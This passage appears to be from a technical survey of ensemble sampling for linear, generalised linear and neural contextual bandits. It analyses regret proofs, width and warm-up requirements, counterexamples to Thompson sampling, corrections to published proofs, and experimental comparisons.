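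A possible solution is to restrict the noise to the span of the $K$ arms' gradients. The distance is then about $\sigma_R\sqrt{K/(\lambda N)}$, and every arm still gets the full variance in the linear model. This would require computing $K$ gradients once, at the start. The coverage assumption therefore seems avoidable for fixed arms, although one would still have to recheck the approximation error in the proof with the shifted penalty.

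### Width

The theorem requires the width $N$ of the hidden layers to satisfy

$$\frac{N}{(\log N)^3}\ge C\max\Big\{\frac{TL^{12}}{\lambda},\;\frac{T^7L^{18}(\lambda+LT)^6}{\lambda^8},\;\frac{L^{21}T^7(1+\sqrt{T/\lambda})^6}{\lambda^7}\Big\}$$

for an unspecified constant $C$. With 10,000 rounds, three layers of weights and $\lambda=1$, the second term is the largest, at about $3\times10^{63}$. Taking $C=1$ and including the logarithms raises the width to about $10^{70}$. The powers are so high because the approximation error shrinks only like $N^{-1/6}$, so any factor in the error appears in the width raised to the sixth power.

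Even this width isn't enough for the stated regret bound. The last term of the error $\varepsilon(N)$ contains a factor of about $T^{5/3}\cdot T^{1/2}=T^{13/6}$. The smallest width allowed is of order $T^{13}$, up to logarithms, so $N^{-1/6}$ only cancels this factor and leaves an error of constant size. The term $4T\varepsilon(N)$ in the regret bound then grows in proportion to $T$. Sun and colleagues state that $T\varepsilon(N)$ stays bounded up to logarithms, but that requires a network about $T^6$ times wider. In the example, the required width rises from about $10^{63}$ to $10^{87}$, before constants and logarithms. Correcting the width requirement does not change the growth rate of regret. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that the width exceed an unspecified polynomial in $T$ and the other quantities.

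Sun and colleagues call their width condition "highly conservative" and report that moderate widths are sufficient in their experiments, where the networks have 20 units per layer. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithm but weaker support for the theorem, because the proof assumes that the network's features stay almost fixed during training, and in a network of that size they can change substantially. The algorithm could therefore work well with small networks for a different reason than the one given in the proof.

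### A known horizon

The ensemble size, the noise, the step size and the width all depend on the number of rounds, $T$, so $T$ must be known in advance. Sun and colleagues remove this requirement by restarting the algorithm at around rounds 100, 262, 685 and so on, with settings chosen for the length of the next stretch. Each stretch is about 2.6 times as long as the one before. The algorithm discards all its data at each restart, but the full schedule of restarts raises the regret bound by a factor of at most 3.3.

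For generalised linear models, such as the logistic model for clicks, they also give a version that keeps the data, which lowers the factor to 1.78. At the start of each stretch, it redraws the noise for all past rewards and pulls some extra arms. They do not extend this to Neural-ES because a longer horizon needs a wider network, which must start training from scratch. In principle, the new network could still train on the old rewards with new noise.

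### Nonlinear models without a linear approximation

For generalised linear models, a proof has to deal with nonlinearity directly. GLM-ES, the ensemble method of Sun and colleagues for these models, fits each member to its perturbed rewards by maximum likelihood, with a regulariser that penalises large coefficients. It includes initial noise on the regulariser, so it has no coverage problem. The proof is difficult because the noise affects the curvature of the fit.

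Let $\hat\theta$ be the fit to the real rewards and $\tilde\theta$ the fit to the perturbed ones. At each fit the gradient of the loss is zero, and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\tilde\theta-\hat\theta=Q^{-1}\Big(c\,w+\sum_s x_sz_s\Big),\qquad Q=\lambda I+\sum_s q_s\,x_sx_s^\top,$$

where $w$ is the initial noise, $c$ is a constant and $q_s$ is the average slope of the reward function between the two fits' predictions for arm $x_s$. In a linear model every slope is 1, so $Q$ is the matrix $V$ and the shift is Gaussian for fixed arms. Here $Q$ depends on $\tilde\theta$ and therefore on the noise.

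For example, a logistic model with $\lambda=1$ might have one arm, with feature 1 and 50 clicks in 100 pulls. The fit is $\hat\theta=0$, where the logistic curve has slope 0.25, so $Q$ starts at 26. Noise that adds up to 26 should shift the estimate by 1, and it actually shifts it by 1.09. Noise that adds up to 60 should shift it by 2.3, but actually shifts it by 10. The perturbed data then contain 110 clicks in 100 pulls, and only the penalty keeps the estimate finite.

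More noise therefore also means more error. To guarantee optimism with constant probability, the proof requires

$$\sigma_R\ge b_1+e\,b_2\,(R+\bar R)\,\sigma_R.$$

Here $b_1$ plays the role of the confidence radius, and $b_2$ is another factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$. $R$ measures how much the artificial noise changes the slopes, and $\bar R$ measures how much the error in $\hat\theta$ changes them. In a linear model both are zero, and matching the noise to the confidence radius is enough. Otherwise $\sigma_R$ appears on both sides of the condition. If $e\,b_2(R+\bar R)$ is 1 or more, no amount of noise is enough, and raising $\sigma_R$ makes the condition harder to satisfy because $R$ grows with it.

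GLM-ES handles this with a warm-up phase that collects enough data to keep the slopes nearly constant. If $R$ and $\bar R$ are both at most $1/\sigma_R$, the condition becomes $\sigma_R\ge b_1+2e\,b_2$, which noise of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$ satisfies. $R$ is roughly proportional to the largest change in any prediction, and that change is at most of order $\sigma_R\sqrt{d\log T}$ times the largest uncertainty of any arm. The warm-up must therefore reduce every arm's uncertainty to order $(d\log T)^{-3/2}$.

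To do this efficiently, the algorithm divides its warm-up pulls so as to make the largest uncertainty as small as possible. With the best division, the largest squared uncertainty after $\tau$ pulls is of order $d/\tau$. Setting this equal to $(d\log T)^{-3}$ gives

$$\tau\approx d^4(\log T)^3.$$

This warm-up is much shorter than the order-$d^9$ warm-up in earlier work by Liu, but it is still very long. If the constant is 1, the formula gives about 125 million warm-up rounds for 20 features and a horizon of 10,000 rounds. Even two features would require about 12,500. With 20 features, the horizon must be at least about 1.5 billion rounds for the warm-up to fit.

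The proof also assumes that the slope of the reward function has a positive lower bound everywhere. This excludes the logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches 0 and 1. A lower bound over the range of predictions that occur would probably be enough, since the warm-up keeps the estimates close to the truth. But the proof uses the lower bound everywhere to show that the estimates stay close, so under the weaker assumption it would first need another way to bound the range of predictions.

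In theory, GLM-ES has one advantage over Neural-ES, which is that its ensemble size need not depend on the number of arms. The bracketed expression in the formula for $\tilde\theta-\hat\theta$ is the same kind of sum as in a linear ensemble, so the members share a clock and the Brownian argument of Janz and colleagues applies. The noise must satisfy $\sigma_R\ge40(b_1+2e\,b_2)$, and an ensemble of order $d\log T$ is then large enough. If the networks change their features during training, each member develops its own gradients, so the members no longer share a clock and this advantage is lost. Janz and colleagues describe the case of separate clocks as "substantially more delicate" and leave nonlinear models as an open direction.

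## Counterexamples and corrected proofs

The proofs of optimism require noise about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the Bayesian value. Constructed examples show that smaller noise can fail badly, though only under special conditions. Some of the published proofs had errors, and the corrected versions show which steps are easy to get wrong.

### Thompson sampling without inflated noise

Russo and colleagues listed as an open problem whether the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the regret bound for linear Thompson sampling can be removed. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) proved in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that in general it cannot. The best arm may be nearly parallel to the estimation error $E=\theta^*-\hat\theta$, while the algorithm's random shift has a component along any given arm of only about $1/\sqrt d$ times its length.

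Their simplest example has an adversary who knows $\theta^*$ and chooses the arms. The entries of $\theta^*$ and the reward noise are standard Gaussian, and $\lambda=1$. In each of the first $d$ rounds, the algorithm has only one arm, a unit vector along the next coordinate axis. After that it always chooses between the zero vector, which earns nothing, and the arm

$$A=\frac{2E-\hat\theta}{\sqrt d}.$$

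For large $d$, the arm $A$ has a true mean of about $\sqrt d/2$ and an estimated mean of about $-\sqrt d/2$. The algorithm plays $A$ only if its random shift raises the estimate above zero. The shift has a standard deviation of about 1.12 in the direction of $A$, so it must raise the estimate by about $0.45\sqrt d$ standard deviations. Playing the zero vector gives no information, so the probability of playing $A$ is the same in the next round.

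The table gives the resulting probabilities, calculated for vectors of typical length.

| Features | Standard deviations needed | Chance of playing $A$ per round | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.0008 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.000004 | 258,000 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 0.0000000001 | 8 billion |

If the algorithm multiplies its noise by $\sqrt d$, the chance is about one in three for any number of features. An upper confidence bound algorithm would play $A$ immediately, because its bonus covers the whole confidence ellipsoid.

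The wait before the algorithm tries $A$ grows roughly like $e^{d/10}$. The regret is therefore linear only up to a time that is exponential in $d$, and for a fixed number of features the algorithm eventually tries $A$ and learns from it. "Linear regret" here means failure over any realistic horizon when $d$ is large, not failure for every $T$.

### The same failure without an adversary

The main examples in Hamidi and Bayati do not rely on the possibly unfair assumption of an adversary who knows the true parameter. The arms are set in advance, and the only problem is that the algorithm assumes the wrong variance for the prior or the reward noise. Hamidi and Bayati do mention one case where a similar adversary could arise. A firm with better data could take part in a competitor's marketplace through intermediaries and disrupt its experiments.

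The first example consists of many small blocks with two features each. In a block, the algorithm plays each of the two unit vectors once and then chooses between them. Suppose it assumes a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while the true values are $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$. After these three rounds, the sum of its two estimates has a mean of

$$\frac{s^2-\sigma^2}{6\sqrt{\pi(s^2+\sigma^2+2)}},$$

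although the true sum has mean zero.

Rewards with less noise than the algorithm assumes can cause this bias. Suppose the rewards have no noise and $s=1$. Because the algorithm assumes noise, it shrinks a first observation $y$ to an estimate of $y/2$. A second pull of the same arm returns $y$ again and moves the estimate to $2y/3$. The algorithm tends to choose the arm with the higher $y$, so the second pull raises that arm's estimate on average, here by 0.054 per block. If the noise matched the assumption, the second reward would average $y/2$, and the estimate would not change on average.

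A bias of 0.054 is small, but it has the same sign in every block. With $n$ independent blocks, Hamidi and Bayati give the algorithm a choice between the zero vector and an arm $A$ that points against the bias in all $2n$ coordinates, scaled by $1/\sqrt n$. The biases add up to about $-0.054\sqrt n$ in the estimate for $A$, while the standard deviation of the random shift in this direction is 0.91 for every $n$. With probability at least about 0.08, $A$ is better than the zero vector by at least $\sqrt2$, but the algorithm estimates its reward to be far below zero. The expected regret is then at least about 0.11 per round for an exponentially long time.

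By a rough calculation, with noiseless rewards and $s=1$, this example needs more than 10,000 features before the chance of playing a good $A$ falls below 1 in 10,000 per round. Fewer features would be enough if the mismatch in the variances were larger. Hamidi and Bayati also construct an example in which the arms are the same in every round, so fixing the set of arms does not prevent the failure either.

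### What this means for ensembles

The adversarial example is worse for an ensemble with stored noise than for Thompson sampling. The algorithm has no choice of arms in the first $d$ rounds, so the members' noise is still exactly Gaussian after them. With 100 features, 25 members and uninflated noise, the chance that any member then prefers $A$ is about 1 in 10,000. If none does, the ensemble never plays $A$, because it keeps playing the zero vector. This changes neither the ridge estimate nor any member's noise, since the noise is multiplied by the feature vector when it enters the estimate. Thompson sampling would first play $A$ after 258,000 rounds on average, but the ensemble's regret is linear for all $T$.

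Adding members helps little, because an ensemble would need about 258,000 of them for the expected number that prefer $A$ to reach one. Increasing the noise helps much more. If each member's noise is $\sqrt d=10$ times larger, about a third of the members prefer $A$, and the chance that none of the 25 do is about 5 in 100,000. Janz and colleagues likewise advise increasing the noise before adding members.

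The counterexamples rule out a general frequentist theorem that gives the same regret rate as the existing ensemble bounds when the ensemble's noise is only as large as the reward noise. They don't contradict the existing bounds, which assume inflated noise. They also don't show that an ensemble with small noise fails on ordinary problems, because in the first example the arms depend on the algorithm's own estimation error, and in the others a small bias has to accumulate over many features.

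### Small errors that never go away

Hamidi and Bayati's algorithm samples exactly from a posterior based on wrong assumptions. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) studies the opposite case, where the assumptions are right but the algorithm samples from an approximation $Q_t$ to the exact posterior $\Pi_t$. The paper measures the error by an alpha-divergence, a family of distances between distributions, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets which kinds of error count most. For every $\alpha>0$, it gives examples in which the divergence stays below a small constant but the algorithm still picks the worse arm with constant probability in every round, so its regret is linear.

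A bandit with two arms, whose means are 0.6 and 0.4, shows how this can happen. In each round, the algorithm samples from the exact posterior $\Pi_t$ with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws a model that favours the worse arm. Call the resulting sampling distribution $Q_t$. At $\alpha=1$ the alpha-divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\Pi_t$ to $Q_t$, which is at most $-\log0.99\approx0.01$ here however much data the algorithm has. But the algorithm keeps losing at least 0.002 in reward per round on average, because $Q_t$ never rules out the worse arm, as the exact posterior would when data accumulate.

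For $\alpha\le0$, this example no longer works, because the divergence heavily penalises $Q_t$ for giving probability to models that the posterior has nearly ruled out. The approximation can still fail by leaving out models that the posterior allows. Suppose the posterior gives a 1% chance that a rarely tried arm is the best, and the approximation rounds this to zero. At $\alpha=0$ the divergence is again only 0.01, but the algorithm never tries the arm and so never collects the data that could correct the mistake. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* proves that choosing arms uniformly at random for $\log T$ rounds is enough to restore sublinear regret in this case.

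A small ensemble makes the second kind of error. With $m$ members, an arm's probability of being chosen is a multiple of $1/m$, so an arm whose posterior probability is far below $1/m$ usually has probability zero of being chosen. Because the noise is stored, as in the earlier two-arm example, that probability stays at zero until the algorithm plays the arm for some other reason. A few forced pulls would give every member new data and new noise, but the theorem does not cover ensembles.

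The paper shows that a small divergence alone cannot guarantee low regret with approximate sampling, but it does not rule out low regret.

### When uninflated noise is enough

The failures above depend on the best arm repeatedly pointing in an unlucky direction. Hamidi and Bayati show that if the optimal arm is diverse enough, a slightly modified version of Thompson sampling works with an inflation factor that does not grow with $d$, up to logarithms. For an arm whose direction is unrelated to the estimation error, this is because only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the error's length lies along that arm. The same is true of the random shift, so noise of the ordinary size has a good chance of offsetting the error.

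Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and Why Randomised Exploration Works (in Linear Bandits)*, prove regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, without inflating the noise or using an optimism argument. Their proof requires the set of arms to be smooth and strongly convex, so its boundary has no corners or flat parts. A ball meets this condition, unlike a finite set of arms.

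A rough calculation for the unit ball shows why curvature matters. Let $\theta^*$ have length 1. The best arm under $\tilde\theta$ is the unit vector in the same direction, so errors in $\tilde\theta$ tilt the arm. Let $\delta_i$ be the tilt in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The round's regret is about $\frac12\sum_i\delta_i^2$, and the round adds $\delta_i^2$ to the matrix $V$ in direction $i$. The regret from exploration is therefore roughly proportional to the information gained in these directions.

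Write $v_i$ for the entry of $V$ in direction $i$. If the estimation error and the artificial noise each contribute $\sigma^2/v_i$ to the average of $\delta_i^2$, then $v_i$ grows by about $2\sigma^2/v_i$ per round and reaches about $2\sigma\sqrt t$. The loss in round $t$ is about $(d-1)\sigma/(2\sqrt t)$, which adds up to

$$R(T)\approx(d-1)\,\sigma\sqrt T.$$

With ten features, $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, this is 450. Multiplying the noise by $\sqrt d$ would raise the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{(d+1)/2}$, or about 2.3 for ten features. On the ball, inflation thus costs about the same factor of $\sqrt d$ that appears in the general bounds, and it brings no benefit. (The calculation treats the estimation error as if the algorithm had collected its data without looking at the rewards, which a real proof cannot do.)

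In the adversarial example, by contrast, the algorithm chooses between two isolated points, so it learns nothing from a random shift that is too small to make it switch arms. The neural results assume a finite set of arms, so they fall under this less favourable case.

### The 2017 analysis and a Bayesian replacement

Lu and Van Roy's original 2017 paper on ensemble sampling contained an error in its regret analysis for linear bandits. Their result for a fixed sequence of arms is sound, but a regret bound also has to cover arms that the ensemble chooses. Sun and colleagues credit the first regret bound for ensemble sampling to *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), by Qin, Wen, Lu and Van Roy.

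The new analysis bounds Bayesian regret and makes no use of optimism. It builds on an information-theoretic argument that Russo and Van Roy developed for Thompson sampling. This argument compares the squared expected loss in a round with the information the round provides about which arm is best. For Thompson sampling in a linear bandit with rewards in a range of length 1, the ratio of the two is at most $d/2$. The total information cannot exceed $\log K$, the most uncertainty there can be about which of $K$ arms is best. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the regret is at most

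$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,d\,T\log K}.$$

With ten features, 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 440. The frequentist bounds for the same horizon exceed the number of rounds, though they do not rely on a prior.

Thompson sampling plays arm $a$ with the posterior probability $p_a$ that it is the best, while an ensemble plays it with probability $q_a$, the share of members in which that arm has the highest estimated reward. If the $m$ members were independent draws from the posterior, the expected value of $\sum_a|q_a-p_a|$ would be at most $\sqrt{K/m}$. When the regret in each round is at most 1, this difference adds at most $\frac12\sqrt{K/m}$ to the expected regret per round, or $\frac T2\sqrt{K/m}$ over $T$ rounds.

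The bound of Qin and colleagues has a similar form, with one term for Thompson sampling and one of order $T\sqrt{K/m}$, up to smaller factors, for the finite ensemble. Their proof must also account for the dependence between the members' noise and the arms. The second term falls to order $\sqrt T$ only when the ensemble has on the order of $KT$ members, which is 500,000 for 50 arms and 10,000 rounds. With only 10,000 members, an algorithm that uses each one once already matches Thompson sampling exactly over those rounds. The result was a valid starting point, but it could not explain why small ensembles work.

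It also relies on a correct prior and a correct noise distribution. In Hamidi and Bayati's examples, a mismatch in one variance is enough to invalidate the Bayesian argument for Thompson sampling itself.

### How the Neural-ES bound changed

The October 2025 version of Sun and colleagues' paper claimed regret of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ for Neural-ES. The current version proves $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. In the example with 50 random arms, where $\tilde d$ is about 34, the new rate is about six times larger, although the algorithm itself did not get worse.

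The difference comes from the lemma that bounds the artificial noise. The current lemma includes the determinant term needed for stored noise, whereas the earlier rate is the one that follows from Jia and colleagues' bound for fresh noise, which has no such term. Sun and colleagues say their new lemma was inspired by Jia and colleagues' lemma but needs a considerably different proof. Oddly, the October version already used the right kind of inequality for stored noise in its proof for GLM-ES, the method for generalised linear models, so its GLM-ES bound had the factor $d^{3/2}$.

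A second lemma, which concerns the error of the ridge estimate rather than the artificial noise, also changed. The earlier version stated that, given the history $\mathcal F_{t-1}$, the estimate lies within its confidence bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the history already determines the estimate, so this conditional probability is either 0 or 1. The current version states that the bound holds in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$, averaged over histories. The rest of the proof needs this guarantee, which follows from the inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

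The current version also states two conditions that the earlier one did not: the coverage assumption on the initial pulls, with its constant $\rho$, and the condition that all networks start from the same weights $\theta_0$.

### Repairs to the generalised linear proof

The proof for GLM-ES had a similar coverage problem. The October version added noise to the rewards but not to the regulariser. To simplify the algebra, the proof wrote the noise as a vector of $d$ zeros followed by the noise on each reward. It then applied a Gaussian tail bound that is valid only if every entry is random. For an arm in a direction without data, the bound gives at least a 15% chance of a large upward shift, but the actual shift is always zero.

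The long warm-up phase would often have made the effect of this gap small. With ten features, unit-vector arms along the coordinate axes, and $\lambda=10$, the October version's warm-up of $d^{9/2}$ rounds pulls each arm about 3,200 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The zero entries then account for only about 0.3% of the variance that the proof assumed. The gap would matter more if the arms had only small components in some direction, because even thousands of pulls would then give little data in that direction. The current version closes the gap by drawing an initial noise vector for each member, as Lee and Oh do for linear models.

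Another repair concerns the slopes of the reward function. The earlier proof accounted for how artificial noise changes the slopes, but in part of the calculation it replaced the true parameter with the estimate from the real rewards. The current proof adds a term, $\bar R$, for the resulting error. The warm-up must now keep both this error and the noise's effect on the slopes small.

The additive term in the GLM-ES regret bound, which pays for the warm-up, has meanwhile fallen from $d^{9/2}$ to $d^4$. This comes from a better choice of one exponent. The proof requires the change in the slopes to be at most $\sigma_R^{-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithms, values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1 lead to

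$$\sigma_R\approx d^{1/(2\varepsilon)},\qquad \text{warm-up}\approx d^{\,3+1/\varepsilon}.$$

The earlier version used $\varepsilon=2/3$ and the current one uses $\varepsilon=1$. With 20 features, a horizon of 10,000 rounds and all constants set to 1, this change reduces the warm-up given by the formula, including its logarithms, from about 1.7 billion rounds to 125 million. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 1 would make the warm-up grow again, like $d^{3+\varepsilon}$, because the noise must be at least of order $\sqrt d$ anyway.

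The new choice, $\varepsilon=1$, also makes the main term of the bound correct. The October version used $\varepsilon=2/3$, for which the noise is of order $d^{3/4}$. Multiplying this by the $\sqrt d$ from the concentration bound and the $\sqrt{dT}$ from the sum of the uncertainties gives regret of order $d^{7/4}\sqrt T$, not the stated $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise is of order $\sqrt d$, which gives the stated rate.

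### Assuming more randomness than there is

Several of these proofs needed correction because they applied a formula where some of the randomness it requires was missing. The bound for fresh noise does not hold for noise that has already influenced the arms. The conditional confidence statement treated an estimate as random after the history had fixed it, and the GLM-ES proof counted zeros as Gaussian noise. The published proof for Neural-ES still has one such step, where it uses an average failure probability as if it held for every history. Repairing that step barely changes the result, while the corrected bound on stored noise is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, so the type of mistake does not determine how much a correction changes the result.

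The failures of Thompson sampling have a different cause. The algorithm draws fresh noise in every round, and the Gaussian formula gives the exact probability of optimism given the history, but this probability is too small in the examples of Hamidi and Bayati.

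## Experiments on simulated and real data

In published experiments, ensembles of 10 to 25 models often match or outperform other algorithms, with far less artificial noise than the theorems specify. The strength of this evidence for the method depends on how much exploration each test requires.

### Neural-ES on two simulated problems

Sun and colleagues tested Neural-ES on two nonlinear reward functions. In the distance bandit, an arm's mean reward is $-\lVert x-\theta^*\rVert$, so the best arm is the one closest to the hidden point $\theta^*$. In the quadratic bandit, the mean reward is $x^\top AA^\top x/100$, where $A$ is a matrix of standard Gaussian entries. Both problems have 50 fixed arms, 20 features, 10,000 rounds and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

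The ensemble had ten networks, each with three layers of 20 units. The algorithm pulled each arm once, then trained every network in every round with 100 steps of gradient descent. The artificial noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\lambda$ was 1. NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and NPR used networks of the same shape. Sun and colleagues also ran EE-Net, which adds separate networks to guide exploration. They ran two methods by Deb and colleagues as well, NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB, which choose arms at random but give those with better predictions a higher probability. The table gives the average regret over 50 repetitions.

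| Algorithm | Distance | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-ES | 627 ± 58 | 1,050 ± 69 |
| NeuralTS | 926 ± 69 | 1,152 ± 57 |
| NeuFastCB | 1,088 ± 69 | 1,122 ± 73 |
| NeuSquareCB | 1,103 ± 70 | 1,116 ± 86 |
| EE-Net | 1,199 ± 64 | 1,212 ± 77 |
| NeuralUCB | 1,270 ± 81 | 1,174 ± 58 |

Neural-ES has the lowest regret in both columns, but its lead on the quadratic bandit may be chance. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors, but their other results suggest standard errors. They ran Neural-ES on the quadratic bandit for two further comparisons, apparently with the same settings, and got averages of 1,075 and 1,021. If the ± values were standard deviations, these averages would differ by about six standard errors, which is very unlikely for the same algorithm on the same kind of problem. If they are standard errors, the lead over NeuSquareCB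 on the quadratic bandit is only 0.6 standard errors. The lead over NeuralTS on the distance bandit would still be 3.3 standard errors, so it is convincing either way.

The quadratic bandit is also a poor test of exploration, because the noise hides most of the differences between arms. If the arms are unit vectors in random directions, their mean rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.06, an eighth of the reward noise. Choosing arms uniformly at random would then give a regret of about 1,700 over 10,000 rounds, and Neural-ES reduces this by only about 40%. By a rough calculation, an algorithm that ignored the features, pulled each arm 50 times and then stayed with the one with the highest average reward would have a regret of about 800, which is lower than that of any of the neural algorithms.

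The distance bandit leaves more room for learning. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 4,000 if $\theta^*$ and the arms all have length 1, and Neural-ES had a regret of 627. However, a neural network may be unnecessary here. When all arms have the same length, the distance to $\theta^*$ depends only on $x^\top\theta^*$, so a generalised linear model could represent the rewards.

### Running time

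NeuralUCB and NeuralTS took much longer to choose an arm than Neural-ES because they compute an uncertainty for every arm from the network's gradients, whereas Neural-ES and NPR only evaluate a network. Sun and colleagues report that Neural-ES also updated its models considerably faster than NPR, and they attribute this to storing the noise and training incrementally.

They updated the ensemble members in parallel, so the comparison is of waiting time. It does not show that an ensemble needs less total computation than a single network with fresh noise.

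### More members help only a little

Sun and colleagues first tested GLM-ES with ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 members on a logistic bandit, in which an arm's mean reward is a logistic function of $x^\top\theta^*$. With five members, the results were unstable and regret was still growing quickly late in the run, which fits the earlier account of small ensembles getting stuck. Fifty members did only marginally better than ten.

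A second test used ensembles of up to 10,000 members, with 10,000 rounds and 50 repetitions. The linear problem had 200 arms and 100 features, and the other two had 50 arms and 20 features.

| Members | Linear | Logistic | Neural, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 434 | 369 | 1,075 |
| 25 | 422 | 361 | 1,071 |
| 50 | 408 | 366 | 1,076 |
| 200 | 407 | 358 | 1,026 |
| 1,000 | 406 | 347 | 1,045 |
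| 10,000 | 401 | 353 | 1,018 |
| Best other algorithm | 477 | 401 | 1,187 |

Going from 10 to 10,000 members reduced regret by only 5 to 7%. Two of the neural ensemble's ten-member averages differed by about as much. Some ensembles in the linear column had at most half as many members as features. Janz and colleagues proved that such ensembles can have linear regret when every point of the unit ball is an arm, but with this finite set of random arms, the small ensembles did almost as well as the largest one.

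The last column also casts doubt on the comparison with other algorithms. With 10,000 members, about 63% of rounds use a member for the first time, so the ensemble behaves much like NPR, which redraws its noise every round. Yet NPR's regret was 1,187, which is 17% higher. Most of this gap probably comes from the size of the noise or the way the networks were trained, rather than from storing the noise. The linear column has a similar problem. The best other algorithm there was Thompson sampling, which a very large linear ensemble closely resembles when both use the same amount of noise, so the difference between 401 and 477 probably comes from different amounts of noise.

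### Noise, network size and restarts

Sun and colleagues varied the artificial noise for GLM-ES on the logistic bandit. With very little noise, the ensemble members were nearly identical and the algorithm behaved greedily. Its regret grew quickly late in the run, apparently because it had settled on inferior arms. With very large noise, regret was high from the start because the noise obscured the rewards. A standard deviation of about 0.1, a fifth that of the reward noise, worked best.

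Sun and colleagues varied the network's size only for Neural-ES on the quadratic bandit. Very small networks did worse, networks larger than the standard one did not improve results significantly, and extra width helped more than extra layers. The researchers consider this consistent with their theorem, which requires wide networks. But the required width is far beyond that of any practical network, and the benefit stopped at ordinary sizes. A simpler explanation is that very small networks cannot represent the reward function.

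They also ran versions that do not require the horizon in advance, and the results were competitive. The length of the first stretch hardly mattered, but a growth factor far from 2.6 raised regret. The printed settings for the GLM-ES versions must contain a mistake, because they would make the algorithm spend all 10,000 rounds warming up. They set a warm-up of $100(\log L)^3$ rounds for a stretch of $L$ rounds, which is about 9,800 rounds when $L=100$.

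### Larger problems and real data

Sun and colleagues also ran a longer linear test of 50,000 rounds, with 200 or 1,000 arms and 100 or 500 features. The linear ensemble had the lowest average regret in all four cases. In the largest, its regret was 1,811, compared with 2,038 for Thompson sampling and 2,879 for epsilon-greedy. They report standard errors for this test, and the ensemble's lead over the next-best algorithm never exceeds about one standard error. The consistent order is encouraging, but each result alone is weak evidence.

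In another test, the ensemble stayed at 25 members while the number of arms in a logistic bandit rose from 500 to 10,000. GLM-ES's regret rose by 38%, and the other three algorithms' regret rose by 34 to 50%. The results show no sign that 25 members became too few, which fits the theorem in which the ensemble size depends on the number of features, not the number of arms.

The real data came from the Shuttle, Mushroom, Adult and Covertype classification datasets in the public UCI repository. The arms are the possible classes, and an algorithm earns a reward for choosing the right one. Over ten repetitions, Neural-ES had regret similar to or lower than that of NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and NPR, and it took less time. Each round presents a new example, so the feature vectors keep changing, and the Neural-ES theorem does not cover this case.

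These datasets may not require much exploration. Mushroom and Adult have only two classes, so a wrong answer reveals the right one. The algorithms don't directly make this inference, but the constantly changing examples also produce varied data, which is one of the conditions under which a greedy algorithm can succeed.

### Earlier experiments

Lu and Van Roy tested ensemble sampling on simulated networks in 2017. One problem had 100 arms, and the mean reward was the output of a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs. An ensemble of ten did better than the best-tuned epsilon-greedy, and an ensemble of 50 had regret orders of magnitude lower. In a second problem, where the reward came from a network with 50 hidden units, a moderately sized ensemble also outperformed dropout, which creates random variation by switching off parts of a single network.

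In these tests the algorithm had accurate information about how the problems were generated. Its initial models came from the same distribution as the true network, and its artificial noise had the same standard deviation as the reward noise, which was 10. Bayesian theory predicts that Thompson sampling will do well in this setting without inflated noise. The experiments therefore show that a small ensemble can substitute for Thompson sampling, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the algorithm's assumptions about the problem are wrong.

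Lu and Van Roy also measured how many models an ensemble needs, using independent Gaussian arms, for which exact Thompson sampling is easy. They looked for the smallest ensemble whose regret per round after 2,000 rounds was within 0.03 of Thompson sampling's. The required ensemble size grew more slowly than the number of arms.

Jia and colleagues tested NPR in 2022 on a quadratic bandit with 50 features, where each round offered 20 arms from a pool of 100. The reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and by the same kind of calculation as above, the arms' mean rewards had the same standard deviation. In Sun and colleagues' version, the noise is eight times the spread of the mean rewards, so telling two typical arms apart takes about 64 times as many pulls as in Jia and colleagues' version.

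NPR performed about as well as NeuralUCB and NeuralTS when they used their full matrices, and better than both when they kept only the diagonal. Linear algorithms had much higher regret. The running times of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS grew sharply with network size, while NPR's stayed stable.

Jia and colleagues also used six classification datasets and two recommendation datasets, from the music service Last.fm and the bookmarking service Delicious. In the recommendation tests, an algorithm had to find the one item a user had liked among 25 candidates. NPR did about as well as the other neural methods or better on the classification data, and clearly outperformed them on Last.fm.

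The researchers tuned the amount of noise, the penalty and the step size together, trying 100 combinations with noise values between 0.0001 and 1. For each algorithm, they ran every combination for 1,000 rounds and continued only the best run to round 10,000. The chosen run may therefore have had a lucky start as well as good settings. This applies to all the algorithms compared, but a real system would also incur the losses from the 99 abandoned runs.

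### Ensemble++

A separate group, Li, Xu and colleagues, tested Ensemble++, which recombines its stored noise each round. On linear problems, they measured how many noise vectors it needed to come within 0.02 of Thompson sampling's regret per round. This number grew in proportion to the number of features and hardly changed with the number of arms, as their theorem predicts.

In these linear tests, which lasted 1,000 rounds, ensembles of 512 or 1,024 vectors could do worse than smaller ones when each reward's noise went to one randomly chosen vector and the algorithm also acted on one vector at a time. With 1,024 vectors, most vectors receive one noise value or none in the whole run. Exploration then depends on a few extreme values, which probably explains the poor results. Sun and colleagues give every member new noise after every pull, and their large ensembles did not have this problem.

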